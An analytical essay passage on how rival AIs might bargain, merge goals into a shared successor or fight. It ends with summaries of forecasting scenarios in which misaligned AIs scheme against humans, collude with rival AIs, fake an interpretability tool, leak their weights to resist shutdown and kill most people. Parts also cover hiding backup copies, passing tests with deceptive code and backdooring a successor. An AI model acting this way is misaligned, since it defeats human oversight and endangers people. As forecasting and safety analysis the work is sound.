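If both goals are linear, meaning that every additional unit is worth as much as the last, no weighting of them will make the successor prefer to share the units between A and B. Suppose it gives A's goal a weight of 0.58 and B's goal a weight of 0.42. It would then maximise 0.58x + 0.42(100 − x), where x is A's share. This equals 42 + 0.16x, which rises with x, so the successor would give A all 100 units, and B would prefer to fight for its 32. Under any unequal weighting, the side whose goal has more weight gets everything. With equal weights, the successor has no preference between any two splits.

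A successor that maximised a different formula would carry out the bargain:

0.58 · log(x) + 0.42 · log(100 − x).

A logarithm rises more and more slowly, so each unit that goes to A adds less than the one before. The successor stops moving units to A when moving a little more would add as much to the first term as it would take from the second. That happens when 0.58/x = 0.42/(100 − x), which gives x = 58. If the total later grew to 1,000 units, the same formula would give A 580 and B 420.

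The logarithms are a rule for dividing resources, not a description of what A or B wants, since both have linear goals. The AIs could equally well instruct the successor to spend 58% of its resources on A's goal and 42% on B's, or to draw lots, with a 58% chance of serving only A. In each case, the AIs must agree on the split and write it into the successor, because averaging their goals will not produce it.

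They may also disagree about the facts that determine the split. If A had a 70% chance of winning a war instead of 60%, it could expect 56 units from fighting and would get 66 in the bargain, 8 more than it would get at 60%. A therefore has a reason to exaggerate its strength and to build more weapons before negotiating, so the prospect of a merger could start an arms race. Conditional disclosure would help with the exaggeration but not with the arms race.

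A and B could agree on a design for the successor, build it somewhere both could watch, and then transfer their resources to it a little at a time. Suppose each begins with 50 units and they take turns transferring one. After 17 transfers each, the successor would hold 34 units and A and B would have 33 each. It would then be stronger than either of them alone and could begin to enforce the rest of the deal. Until then, each would risk little by making the next transfer, because it could stop as soon as the other did.

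If A and B had kept the aims of two hostile states, the successor would serve both aims in fixed proportions.

### Why some expect AIs to use these methods

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs would have strong reasons to overcome any practical difficulties in making binding agreements. If AIs could not read each other's minds at first, they might redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. This would take effort, but the benefits could be enormous, because AIs could make many new deals once neither side could break them. They think humans would be left out because humans could not tell an honest design for a shared successor from one meant to cheat them.

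That argument could also apply between AIs. A system several months behind its rival might be no better than humans at checking the rival's proposed successor. It would then have to reject the successor or insist on a simpler design that it could understand. Mutual inspection therefore works best between AIs of similar ability.

The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that robots would keep the peace among themselves through laws that also protected humans. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replied that AIs able to merge their goals would not need such laws. He added that an AI that people could switch off or alter seemingly could not merge with one that lacked such controls. This obstacle might remain after humans were gone. If one AI still obeyed anyone who had a dead president's codes, the other would risk losing its share of a merged AI to whoever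 found them. The first AI would have to remove the mechanism and convince the other that it was gone before they could merge.

### Hidden copies and false code

A rival that opens its code to inspection may have another copy elsewhere. Others can find and punish a person who breaks an agreement, because a person has only one body, but an AI might store itself on a thousand machines. A large data centre would be hard to conceal because running computers need electricity and give off heat, but a copy stored on a disk needs no power and would be easier to hide.

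Greater capability does not clearly solve this problem, because AIs would get better at hiding things as well as finding them. The danger is smaller when the hidden reserve is small compared with the resources committed to the deal. A hidden copy that starts running with 2 units of computing capacity can do little against a successor with 98, unless it helped design the successor and left itself a backdoor.

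The code A shows may also not be the code that controls its missiles. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that have only partial information about each other. They proved that if both sides can always change what their programs do without the other noticing, the stable outcomes are the same as if neither could read the other's program, at least when no player chooses its program at random. So in the prisoner's dilemma, both sides defect. Similarly, if B judges A's program by its answers to a set of test questions, A can submit one that behaves well on the tests and differently everywhere else.

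Partial information can still help if it makes cheating harder to hide. In experiments with programs playing the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in a model where successful programs become more common over time.

To know which code A was running, B would need to control or at least inspect A's hardware, which requires physical access. Better reasoning alone would not be enough. The best reason to prefer a jointly built successor is that both sides can watch the machine from the first chip onward, though they would still have to trust the tools and factories that made the chips. Miller and colleagues imagine a harder case, in which an AI that has changed its goals searches itself for a hidden mechanism that would change them back. Its earlier self might have planted one and then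 falsified its memories. If the AI could not rule this out, it would have trouble assuring others that its new goals would last.

### Reading and passing on goals

FairBot and its relatives are only a few lines long, but today's leading AI systems are neural networks with enormous numbers of learned weights. No one can prove from those weights how a system will behave in a new situation. A 2022 post on the blog Bayesian Investor also expresses doubt that an explicit formula would fully describe an AGI's values. If A cannot specify its goal exactly, it will struggle to write 58% of that goal into a successor.

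This problem should become easier as AIs improve. They might identify the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes and combine those parts without writing the goals down. AIs whose goals were easier to separate and read could make more deals, which would give them an advantage over equally capable AIs that were harder to understand. But progress in reading networks might be slow, and more capable networks might be more complicated. Bayesian Investor expects AGIs at roughly human level to be poor at this kind of cooperation, partly because developers are unlikely to select them for understanding other minds, which evolution did select for in humans. It is hard to predict how long they would take to improve.

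The successor might also not keep to the agreement. Humans might lose control because they cannot give AIs the goals they intend, and the AIs that replace humans could have the same trouble when they build a successor. If A cannot be confident that an AI it helps to build will keep to a 58 to 42 split, it has little reason to prefer that AI to B.

Greater capability would probably weaken this objection too. An AI has to solve much the same problem if it wants to improve itself without changing its goals. An AI that could not solve it might be reluctant to upgrade itself. Power would then shift more slowly between rivals, and they would have less reason to fight. Rivals could also build something more limited than a full successor, such as a fairly simple system that controlled only the missiles and used them against whichever side broke the agreement. This would be easier to check than an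 AI that ran everything.

### Whether rivals would open themselves to inspection

All of this assumes that AIs with different owners would let each other inspect their internal workings. Companies inspect their own models to keep them under control, but they have no obvious reason to give a competitor's AI the same access. Methods that let AIs verify each other's intentions would also help people oversee them, so while people are in charge, AIs may not be able to trust each other without becoming easier to control.

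AIs would still have a reason to keep their code secret after humans are gone, even with no owners to object to sharing it and no human oversight to worry about. If A gave B a full copy of its code to prove its honesty, B could rehearse an attack on the copy thousands of times before trying it on A. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also objects that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways.

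A and B might solve the secrecy problem with a sealed computer that examined both programs, reported only whether each would keep the agreement, and then erased what it had read. As with a successor, they would have to build this computer together and trust it, but it would be smaller and would not need to govern anything. More capable systems might find such a machine easier to design, but they could also do more damage with any code that leaked. Each side would therefore decide whether to allow inspection by comparing what it stood to lose from a war with what it would lose if the other side learned its weaknesses and attacked anyway.

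## When destroying a rival pays

An AI might refuse all of these arrangements because it expects to gain more by destroying its rival. If whoever attacked first would probably win, it could expect this even when the rival was honest and open to inspection.

### The first-strike condition

Fearon describes two gunslingers in a place without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Both would gain from agreeing to leave each other alone, but neither would believe the other's promise, because each would be tempted to shoot as soon as the other turned away. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep a bargain by punishing whoever breaks it, but that doesn't work here because the victim would be dead.

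The bargaining model needs only one change to cover this case. Let p_f be A's chance of winning if it strikes first, and p_s its chance if B strikes first. As before, x is A's share of the prize and c_A and c_B are the losses from fighting. A keeps the peace only if x is larger than p_f − c_A. B would win with probability 1 − p_s by striking first, so it keeps the peace only if its own share, 1 − x, is larger than 1 − p_s − c_B. A peaceful division must therefore satisfy

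p_f − c_A < x < p_s + c_B.

No division of the prize keeps the peace once p_f − p_s exceeds c_A + c_B. Suppose A wins 70% of the time if it strikes first (p_f) and 30% if it strikes second (p_s), and each side loses 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting (c_A and c_B). A then needs more than 0.6 of the prize to keep the peace. So does B, and they can't both get that much. If A's chances were 55% and 45% instead, any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 would keep the peace.

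The problem is worse when the two sides would lose little by fighting. A state that conquers a city usually wrecks much of it, but an AI that breaks into its rival's software might capture the data centres undamaged. If each side would lose only 0.01 by fighting, an advantage of 0.03 for the attacker would be enough to rule out every peaceful division.

As with shifting power, destroying a rival can pay whether or not the AI systems are hostile. Humans would have started a war of this kind only if their own rivalry had left the systems so exposed to each other.

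Fearon doubts that states often meet the condition. In July 1914 European leaders believed that striking first brought a very large advantage, but they had previously lived at peace with the same weapons, and the advantage did not worry them until late in the crisis. He thinks a first-strike advantage usually makes war more likely by narrowing the bargaining range, so that other bargaining problems are more likely to prevent a deal. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, also concludes that first-strike advantages rarely outweigh the costs of war.

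Past peace would be less reassuring between AIs, because one might discover a serious flaw in the other's software in an afternoon. It would lose the advantage when the other next updated its systems, so it would have to strike quickly or not at all. Foresight Institute adds that if one power believes another will soon be able to take over the world, it has a reason to attack, even if the takeover is impossible.

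Fearon points out that some weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely without favouring whoever strikes first. Such weapons would give an AI that cared above all about survival more reason to avoid war.

### Backups, dispersal and detection

For machines, the value of a first strike would depend mainly on how much of a rival the attacker could disable before the rival reacted. In an online essay, the pseudonymous writer A. Nobody imagines an attacker that hides while it maps its target's processors, network links and backups, then strikes everywhere at once. In an attack that might take seconds, software disables the running copies while drones and hacked factory robots destroy the offline backups.

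This attacker waits until it can reach every backup, which could be a long time. Suppose B has 20 hidden backups and A has a 90% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, A finds all 20 only about 12% of the time. With a 99% chance for each, it still misses at least one about 18% of the time. But if B keeps a list of its backups, A could find them all by stealing that list in a single break-in.

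A could also win without finding every copy, because a stored copy can do nothing until a machine runs it. To deter an attack, B needs copies that are already running, with their own power and weapons, at more sites than A can hit at once. Hidden disks mostly mean that A has to keep searching and guarding after it wins. According to A. Nobody, the winner might have to keep this up for a long time but would probably succeed, since it would keep growing while the survivors spent most of their effort on hiding.

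Early detection also protects the defender. If B notices an intruder while A is still mapping B's network, B can disconnect the affected machines and warn others. Once the attack begins, B has much less time, perhaps half an hour against a long-range missile and less than a second against some software attacks. B could set its weapons to retaliate automatically, but it might then mistake a power failure for an attack and start a war.

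Protecting only one side may not be enough. In the earlier example, suppose B spreads out its copies until A's chance of winning with a first strike falls from 0.7 to 0.55, while A remains as vulnerable as before. A will now keep the peace only if it gets more than 0.45. But B's chance of winning with a first strike is still 0.7, so B will not let A have more than 0.4. A peaceful division becomes possible only when A is also harder to destroy. B would therefore benefit from helping A protect itself, as long as the help did not also make A better at attacking.

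### Whether a rival is too dangerous to leave running

On one view, AIs are mortal threats to one another even if striking first brings no advantage. Almost any goal can conflict with what another agent does, and a more powerful agent can interfere more. An AI that wants to build bridges loses steel to one that wants to build spacecraft, and a rival that is equally powerful today may be more powerful next year. Unless an AI happens to value the existence of others, it therefore has a reason to destroy them, change their goals or secure their reliable cooperation.

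This is a better argument for controlling rivals than for destroying them. An AI could secure a rival's cooperation without a fight if the two designed a successor together. The general argument is not enough to determine whether destroying the rival would take fewer resources, because that depends on what the AIs want and what weapons they have.

The writer A. Nobody argues that a single aggressor would ruin any peace. Even if 99 of 100 AIs prefer to cooperate, the hundredth might be a hunter that destroys other AIs. The other 99 cannot be sure that no hunter exists, so each would be safest if it attacked first. But AIs that fear a hunter could watch for it together and defend one another. An AI that destroyed a peaceful neighbour as a precaution would look like the hunter to the rest, and they would have good reason to destroy it.

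A third AI can deter an attack even if it would not always intervene. Suppose A, B and C each have 30 units of computing capacity. If A attacks B, it has a 70% chance of ending up with 60 units and a 30% chance of ending up with nothing. The attack is worth 42 units on average, more than the 30 that A already has. But suppose there is also a 50% chance that C sees the attack, joins B and destroys A. The attack is then worth 21 units on average, so A does better by not attacking. A would hold back if it thought C was more than about 29% likely to intervene.

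However, C might prefer to let the other two weaken each other. A might also disguise the attack by making its victim's collapse look like an ordinary technical failure, though that might fool human engineers more easily than another AI. If only two AIs were left, there would be no witnesses.

A living rival can also be useful. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys and could easily catch the young ones, but leave them alone, apparently because the monkeys' presence helps the wolves find rodents. In the example where each side lost 0.1 by fighting, suppose each would also lose trade worth 0.15 if the other were gone. The combined losses would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, more than the first-strike advantage of 0.4, so an even split would hold.

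But AIs may be easier to replace than human trading partners. After destroying B, A could run copies of itself on B's machines and do B's work. B would be worth keeping only for what A could not easily copy or take, such as discoveries A would not have made on its own.

### Fighters in a large population

If there were thousands of AIs, many would meet as strangers, and a few aggressive ones might do well because most others avoided fights. Biologists study this with the hawk-dove game, which John Maynard Smith and his colleagues developed in the 1970s. Two animals compete for a prize worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injured hawk loses C. A dove retreats if the other animal fights.

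When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize or being injured, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. A hawk that meets a dove gets V and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get V/2 each. If h is the share of hawks, the average results are:

hawk: h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V

dove: (1 − h)V/2.

Hawks and doves get the same average payoff when the share of hawks, h, equals V/C. With V = 2 and C = 10, hawks make up 20% of the population and both types get 0.8 on average. If the share of hawks fell to 10%, hawks would get 1.4 and doves 0.9, so hawks would become more common. If it rose to 50%, hawks would lose 1 on average while doves gained 0.5, so hawks would become rarer. Everyone would do better in a population of only doves, where each gets 1, but a single hawk in that population would get 2.

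If the prize (V) is worth more than the harm from an injury (C), fighting is always the better choice, and the whole population ends up fighting. With V = 2 and C = 1, a hawk that meets another hawk still gets 0.5, while a dove that meets a hawk gets nothing.

Backups make a first strike less decisive, but they also reduce C, because an AI that loses a fight can restart from a stored copy. If better backups reduced C from 10 to 4, the stable share of hawks would rise from 20% to 50%. AIs that nobody could fully destroy might therefore have more small fights but try to eliminate one another less often.

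### Natural selection among AIs

The hawk-dove game assumes that successful types become more common. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this will happen among AIs. Natural selection requires only that AIs differ, that new ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others, so it can happen without genes.

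Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own kind at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. An AI whose only rule is to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will often do better and companies will copy it. A new generation of AIs might take minutes to produce, so such changes could add up quickly. He also expects that some AIs able to edit their own goals would come to value only spreading and would displace AIs that spent resources on anything else.

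Hendrycks is mainly concerned with what this would do to humans and is less clear about how AIs would treat one another. He thinks they could cooperate because they can repay favours and are more closely related to each other than to people. But he points out that chimpanzees cooperate within their troop and attack other troops, and he warns that selection could leave AIs in endless conflict.

*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Hendrycks offers only verbal arguments when he could have used the many formal models in evolutionary biology and economics. This matters because selection in the hawk-dove game produces a population with few fighters or only fighters, depending on how harmful injuries are, and a verbal argument is not enough to tell which to expect.

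According to Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, AIs would develop selfish instincts only if people let them evolve through blind natural selection. Once humans were gone, they could no longer prevent this. But AIs that deliberately designed their successors would choose which traits to pass on, so selection might still not be blind. AIs might also preserve themselves because almost any goal is easier to achieve if they still exist. This reason would apply even to an AI with no evolutionary history, but *The Selfish Machine*, the paper behind that article, sets it aside.

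AIs might also escape selection by copying their goals exactly, which would leave no differences among an AI's copies for selection to act on. But selection could still favour one family of copies over another. Suppose one family reinvests everything and grows by 10% per generation, while another spends a little on building bridges and grows by 9%. If they began at the same size, the first would be about 2.5 times as large as the second after 100 generations and more than 9,000 times as large after 1,000.

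An AI that plans ahead can avoid falling behind in this way. If it wants bridges, it can reinvest everything for now and build the bridges once its position is secure. Until then, it grows as fast as an AI that wants only to grow, so selection does not favour either one. The AI keeps its goals this way, but if attacking neighbours is the fastest way to grow, it will attack them just as the other AI would.

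The outcome may therefore depend on when AIs learn to make binding agreements. If they learned early, they could stop the competition while they still had varied goals. If they learned only after many generations, the AIs left to make the agreement might be those that had been best at taking things from others.

### Property norms

Respect for property can change the result of the hawk-dove game. Suppose each AI fights to keep what it already holds but retreats from what another holds. Such AIs never fight each other, and with V = 2 and C = 10 each gets 1 on average, as in a population of doves. An invading hawk would do well among doves, but here it would lose 1 on average if half of its opponents were owners defending their property. Respect for property can therefore last even if no AI cares about fairness. It fails if losing a fight does little damage. With C = 1, the hawk would get 1.25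 on average and begin to spread.

Barnett and Assadi add that the fear of being robbed next is another reason to respect property. People could vote to confiscate the wealth of everyone over 80, but they do not, partly because they expect to grow old themselves. AIs would also become obsolete as newer ones appeared, so each would want rules that protected older AIs from newer ones.

This fear can protect weak AIs against a fairly strong one. Suppose A holds 44 units of computing capacity, B holds 30 and C holds 26. A proposes to B that they rob C and split its capacity equally. Afterwards A would have 57 units and B would have 43, so A could turn on B next. If B thinks ahead, it will side with C, since together they have 56 units against A's 44.

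It works much less well if A holds 60 units. B and C together have only 40, so A has little to fear from them. The danger of becoming obsolete would not restrain A either if A could control which new AIs appeared. Hendrycks proposes a coalition of AIs that restrains any member trying to dominate the rest, but he recognises that it would be useless against an AI stronger than all the others combined.

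An AI could reach that position without stealing anything. Suppose ten AIs start with equal resources, and one grows by 20% a year while the others grow by 10%. After 26 years it has more than the other nine combined. To stop it before then, they would have to limit growth that broke no rule or attack an AI that had done nothing wrong, because waiting until it stole something would be too late.

Even then, A might leave the others alone. It might be unsure of its strength, gain more from trade than from theft, or worry that its own copies would start robbing one another. But these reasons depend on A's circumstances. A would be the AI most able to break the norm, and it would no longer be restrained by the mutual fear that made the norm attractive to every AI.

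### Racing and fighting in space

AIs that spread beyond the solar system would find far more resources than they could quickly use, but they might still waste many of those resources by competing to arrive first. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who send out small craft called seeds. Each seed that reaches a suitable star founds a colony, which gathers resources and launches its own seeds. The first to arrive keeps the star, because nobody can enforce a claim to an unsettled one.

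Suppose a colony can launch N seeds and must launch M for one to survive the journey, so that it founds N/M new colonies on average. If this number is greater than one at the edge of settlement, some colonists can afford to send faster seeds, even if these cost more and fewer survive. They pull ahead of the others and take the next stars. This continues until the leading colonists travel as fast as they can without dying out. If x is the distance between one colony and the next and T is the time between their foundings, they maximise

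x/T, subject to N/M ≥ 1.

A colony could launch 1,000 slow seeds, of which one in 100 survives, and found ten colonies. Or it could use the same resources to launch 50 fast seeds, of which one in 50 survives, and found only one. The slow seeds produce more colonies, but the fast one reaches the untouched stars first. Colonists who put nearly all their resources into speed therefore win at the edge of settlement. No colony has attacked another in this example, and Hanson's model leaves out the resources needed to defend a star.

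The blog post Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) examines how much a civilisation would gain from caring only about speed. It describes hypothetical Eudaimonians, who fill star systems with people leading happy lives, and Locusts, who want only to expand. If the Locusts have a large advantage, they may take almost everything.

The effect of competition depends heavily on the number of generations. *Space races* points out that settlers in Hanson's model travel short distances, so there are many generations and competition has time to change the settlers. Settlers who travelled much farther on each trip would go through few generations. *Relativistic Colonization* describes an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe to every reachable galaxy. Each probe could copy itself to settle the galaxy's stars. With the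 growth rates used earlier, 10% and 9%, the faster-growing family would be only about 3% larger after three generations.

Agreements could also prevent the race. In Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the behaviour of future colonists depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. AIs would find it easiest to coordinate before any of them left, since a patrol could hardly catch a seed travelling near the speed of light. They could divide the stars in advance and build the agreement into every seed.

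War between star systems might favour either the attacker or the defender. A one-kilogram object moving at 99% of the speed of light carries the energy of more than 100 million tonnes of TNT, and an attacker could predict where a planet will be from its orbit. But a weapon launched at half the speed of light from the nearest star, about 4.2 light years away, would take 8.4 years to arrive, and the defender could see the launch 4.2 years before impact. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning would shrink to about two weeks.

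The defender would have advantages too. It could use the energy of its whole star, while the attacker would have to carry everything it needed. It could also leave its planets and spread its computers over thousands of small craft that changed course unpredictably. If that made it hard to destroy, an attacker would gain little by striking first, and neighbouring AIs could live in peace without trusting each other. But an AI that robbed a distant neighbour might go unpunished for decades, so shared rules would be harder to enforce.

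Phil Torres used evolutionary biology and theories of international relations to argue in Nautilus that spreading through space could make the annihilation of humanity more likely. A published reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls his argument largely flawed. Both are about human settlers, who would change over many generations. AIs that copied their goals exactly would have less reason to grow apart from their own colonies, although colonies founded by rival AIs would still be rivals.

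Distance would make it much harder for A to destroy B completely. If B had colonies around ten stars, A would have to destroy all ten or expect the survivors to retaliate. The greatest danger would come earlier, while everything the two AIs owned was still in one solar system. If B was about to launch its first probes, A might see this as its last chance to destroy B completely.

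## Two published scenarios in which rival AIs make a deal

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published two detailed scenarios in which rival AIs must choose between fighting and settling while everything they own is still on Earth. In both, they settle by building a new AI to enforce their agreement. The scenarios are forecasters' illustrations, not evidence of what such AIs would do. They are useful mainly because they include practical steps that bargaining models leave out, such as who replaces which computers and when.

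Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote the first scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they started over many times. Lifland, who helped write it, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague predictions are more likely to come true, but that working through a specific case is valuable even if it is unlikely.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

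The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. By late 2027 OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, is misaligned. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using it despite warning signs, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain. DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader fears both an American victory and his own country's AI, so he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. The American president refuses because the United States is winning.

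In early 2028 the Chinese model, DeepCent-2, recognises that Agent-5 is scheming against humans, as it would in Agent-5's place. The two want somewhat different things, but neither cares about the country that built it. They agree to support each other against the humans, although their governments would not make a deal. Agent-5 then persuades American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing about the United States. Each government gives its AI more factories, robots and weapons to keep up with the other.

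In 2029 the AIs propose a way out of the arms race they have encouraged. Both countries would replace their AIs with a new one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The two AIs design it together, along with the hardware it runs on, and international monitors watch the replacement. The AIs use the treaty to deceive the humans, but it is a real compromise between the two AIs, because Consensus-1 pursues a mixture of their goals. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 finds that people are in the way of its factories. It kills most of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

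The human rivalry explains why there are two AIs and gives both a pretext for having armies, but neither AI wants its country to win. Only one AI is left when the humans die, so no war between AIs can follow. The deal may still count as one made in a world without humans, because Kokotajlo and colleagues describe December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. By 2029, people could sign the treaty but probably could not have stopped it.

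According to the footnotes, Consensus-1 serves the AIs that designed it, and Agent-5 was built to serve Agent-4, so the Earth of the 2030s is covered with the laboratories and data centres that Agent-4 would have wanted. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the Chinese AI's goals, which may be somewhat different, also have a place in this world, but that they left out the details because these did not seem important. They therefore don't explain how the two AIs divided the future or why the stronger one gave the weaker one anything.

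The scenario's only reason for the compromise is that the AIs did not want to fight each other. An earlier footnote makes this more believable. Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, because starting to colonise space a few years late would forfeit only a tiny fraction of the resources within reach. Such an AI could easily accept a year of negotiations and chip replacement, and would be reluctant to start a war it had even a small chance of losing.

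### Replacing the hardware in stages

In *AI 2027* both sides replace their hardware gradually and at the same time, like the two AIs in the earlier example that handed their resources to a successor one unit at a time. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that a country that broke the agreement when the replacement was 30% complete would have to fight all of its adversary's infrastructure and the 30% of its own that already ran the new AI.

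Suppose each country starts with 100 units of hardware. If 30 units on each side are replaced, a country that defects still controls 70. It faces 130 units, 30 on its own territory and 100 on the other side's. The table also shows what happens if the defector starts with 300 units and its opponent with 100. Each cell lists the defector's hardware first.

| Share replaced on each side | Equal sides | Defector three times as large |
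|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 against 100 | 300 against 100 |
| 10% | 90 against 110 | 270 against 130 |
| 30% | 70 against 130 | 210 against 190 |
| 50% | 50 against 150 | 150 against 250 |

If two countries have equal amounts of hardware, each chip replaced makes defecting less attractive, starting with the first. A country with three times as much hardware as its rival could still outnumber everything against it until a third of the hardware had been replaced. Once more than half has been replaced, no size advantage is enough, because most of the defector's own hardware would fight against it. These figures count only the amount of hardware, and a country with better missiles might win with less.

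The timing matters as much as the amounts. If China had replaced 30 units and America none, America could defect with all 100 of its units and face only 100. *AI 2027* also has a second, happier ending, in which the American AI is aligned and makes a similar deal with DeepCent-2. The two sides pace the replacement to finish at about the same time, and they can replace the most important chips first, so that either side would lose a lot by defecting, even early on. The new chips reveal tampering and can run only AIs that comply with the treaty.

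### If one of the assumptions were false

The deal works only if the AIs can give Consensus-1 the goals they agreed on. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that this would be impossible today but easy once someone had learned to align a superintelligence, because anyone who can make an AI follow a company's specification can also make one follow a treaty. In the story, Agent-4 has already solved a version of this problem to make Agent-5 loyal to it.

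Without that ability, each AI would have to weigh the risk of an unfaithful successor against the losses from a war. In the earlier example of two equal systems contesting 100 units of computing capacity, each could expect 40 units from fighting and 50 from an even split. If an unfaithful successor would leave both with nothing, the deal is worth making only when the successor is more than 80% likely to be faithful. Below that, the AIs might prefer to keep their armies and watch each other. Or they might misjudge the odds, build Consensus-1 anyway, and avoid a war with each other but lose everything to an AI that serves neither of them.

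Sabotage is a greater danger than error. Suppose Agent-5 hid a flaw in the design that made Consensus-1 secretly loyal to it. Each chip that China replaced would then join the American side, and after 30% of the work China would have 70 units against the American side's 130, without having broken any promise. Agent-5 has already fooled OpenBrain with a fake tool for reading its thoughts, which passes every test but always reports that the thoughts are harmless. By mid-2028 it is far beyond the best humans in every field, whereas DeepCent-2 was only mildly superhuman a few months earlier. The story assumes that the Chinese AI can check the design, which is probably the weakest part of the deal.

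If America's lead had been a year instead of three months, Agent-5 might not have needed a deal. It could have used the American military to destroy DeepCent-2, and any human observer would have seen the attack as the last battle between the United States and China. Humans would not have started this fight if the test is whether the AIs would have fought anyway, because Agent-5 would have had the same reason to remove a weak rival even if an American ally had built it.

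Hidden data centres do less damage to the plan, though Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that both sides could easily keep some. Once most of a country's hardware runs the new AI, the AI must use it to search for hidden sites, so keeping a secret reserve gets riskier as the replacement goes on. The plan is less secure in its early stages. If each side starts with 100 units of hardware and 5% has been replaced, a defector would need only 10 hidden units to match its opponents. At 30% it would need 60. A much smaller reserve could still upset the deal if its owner used it to develop a better AI or a new weapon.

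### A deal across three AIs

Humans survive in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project published in early 2026. Steven Veld wrote the story, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose its events. It makes two changes to *AI 2027*: OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind, and Agent-4 does not accept being shut down.

Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover that it is misaligned, so it uses its work on the company's computer security to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent's model, Deep-1, is supposed to study the copy. Deep-1 is also misaligned, and the two AIs secretly join forces in something like a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working throughout DeepCent. Each would prefer to cooperate for now and betray the other later. According to Veld, they don't betray each other because neither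 is ever in a position to seize power alone.

The American government then shuts Agent-4 down and puts most of OpenBrain's computers to work on Elara-3, a rival company's model that appears to be aligned. Agent-4 responds by publishing its own weights. It tells dozens of governments that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance, and more than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it. It gains influence over their weapons and helps terrorist groups make viruses. The Chinese model, which DeepCent has renamed Deep-2, gains control of much of China's military technology.

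Even so, the two AIs put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and much of that chance depends on getting humans to fight one another. In December 2027 an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Elara-3 advises the White House not to escalate, and the United States limits its response to destroying much of Iran's drone force. With a world war now unlikely, Agent-4 and Deep-2 contact Elara-3 and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of space. They agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 will get 25% each. Elara-3 will manage its share for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets more than Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of a stronger government.

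Agent-4 and Deep-2 have a 10% chance of winning a war, yet they get 75% of the prize. Veld says they ask for more than is fair and get it because Elara-3 hates the death and destruction a war would bring and, like the humans it represents, avoids risk. Suppose humans who kept Earth and a quarter of space would have 95% of everything they valued. A war they had a 90% chance of winning would leave them with at most 90% on average, even before counting the dead, so they would accept the offer. But Agent-4 and Deep-2 are closer to indifferent about risk, so they should have preferred any share above about 10% to a war, and Elara-3 could probably have bargained for much more.

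A second Consensus-1 will enforce the split of space. The public knows only about an arms-control treaty, which the same AI will also enforce. Elara-3 tells the White House everything, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell the governments that rely on them only about the treaty. The new AI needs to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the special chips take nearly a year to make. Elara-3 is still improving faster than the other two, so the deal also has to hold as power shifts. As a crude interim solution, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a stronger model.

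Hidden data centres are a much greater threat during this period than in *AI 2027*. Governments hope to keep undeclared hardware below 5% of the world's total. With 90% switched off, a hidden 5% would be half the size of the hardware still running legally, and its cables would be intact. One hidden site could be the only place still able to train a better AI. The plan also relies on human inspectors and intelligence agencies, so two AIs left alone after a pandemic would have to build their own replacements and trust them.

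The deal also depends on the balance of power. Elara-3 could have ignored the threat if it had been further ahead. Veld thinks that if Elara-3 had been slower to catch up, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would eventually have taken over. The three AIs are fairly sure, but not certain, that Consensus-1 will honour the split. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have the most to lose if it doesn't, because by waiting they give up their best chance to threaten anyone.

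Agent-4 exploits the human rivalry in this story, because resentment of the United States persuades governments to run it. Deep-2 uses its position in Beijing in the same way, then abandons the Chinese government. But Elara-3 stays loyal. After the deal, it helps overthrow the Chinese Communist Party and other authoritarian governments, and countries join a world government under American leadership.

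If every human later died, Elara-3 might keep using its quarter of space for American purposes, and Consensus-1 would stop it from taking the rest. If humans had died before the negotiations, Elara-3 would have had no human lives to protect in a war and would probably have demanded a larger share. Agent-4 and Deep-2 might have refused, so a loyal AI could have been more likely to fight after the people it was loyal to had died.

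### Objections to the scenarios

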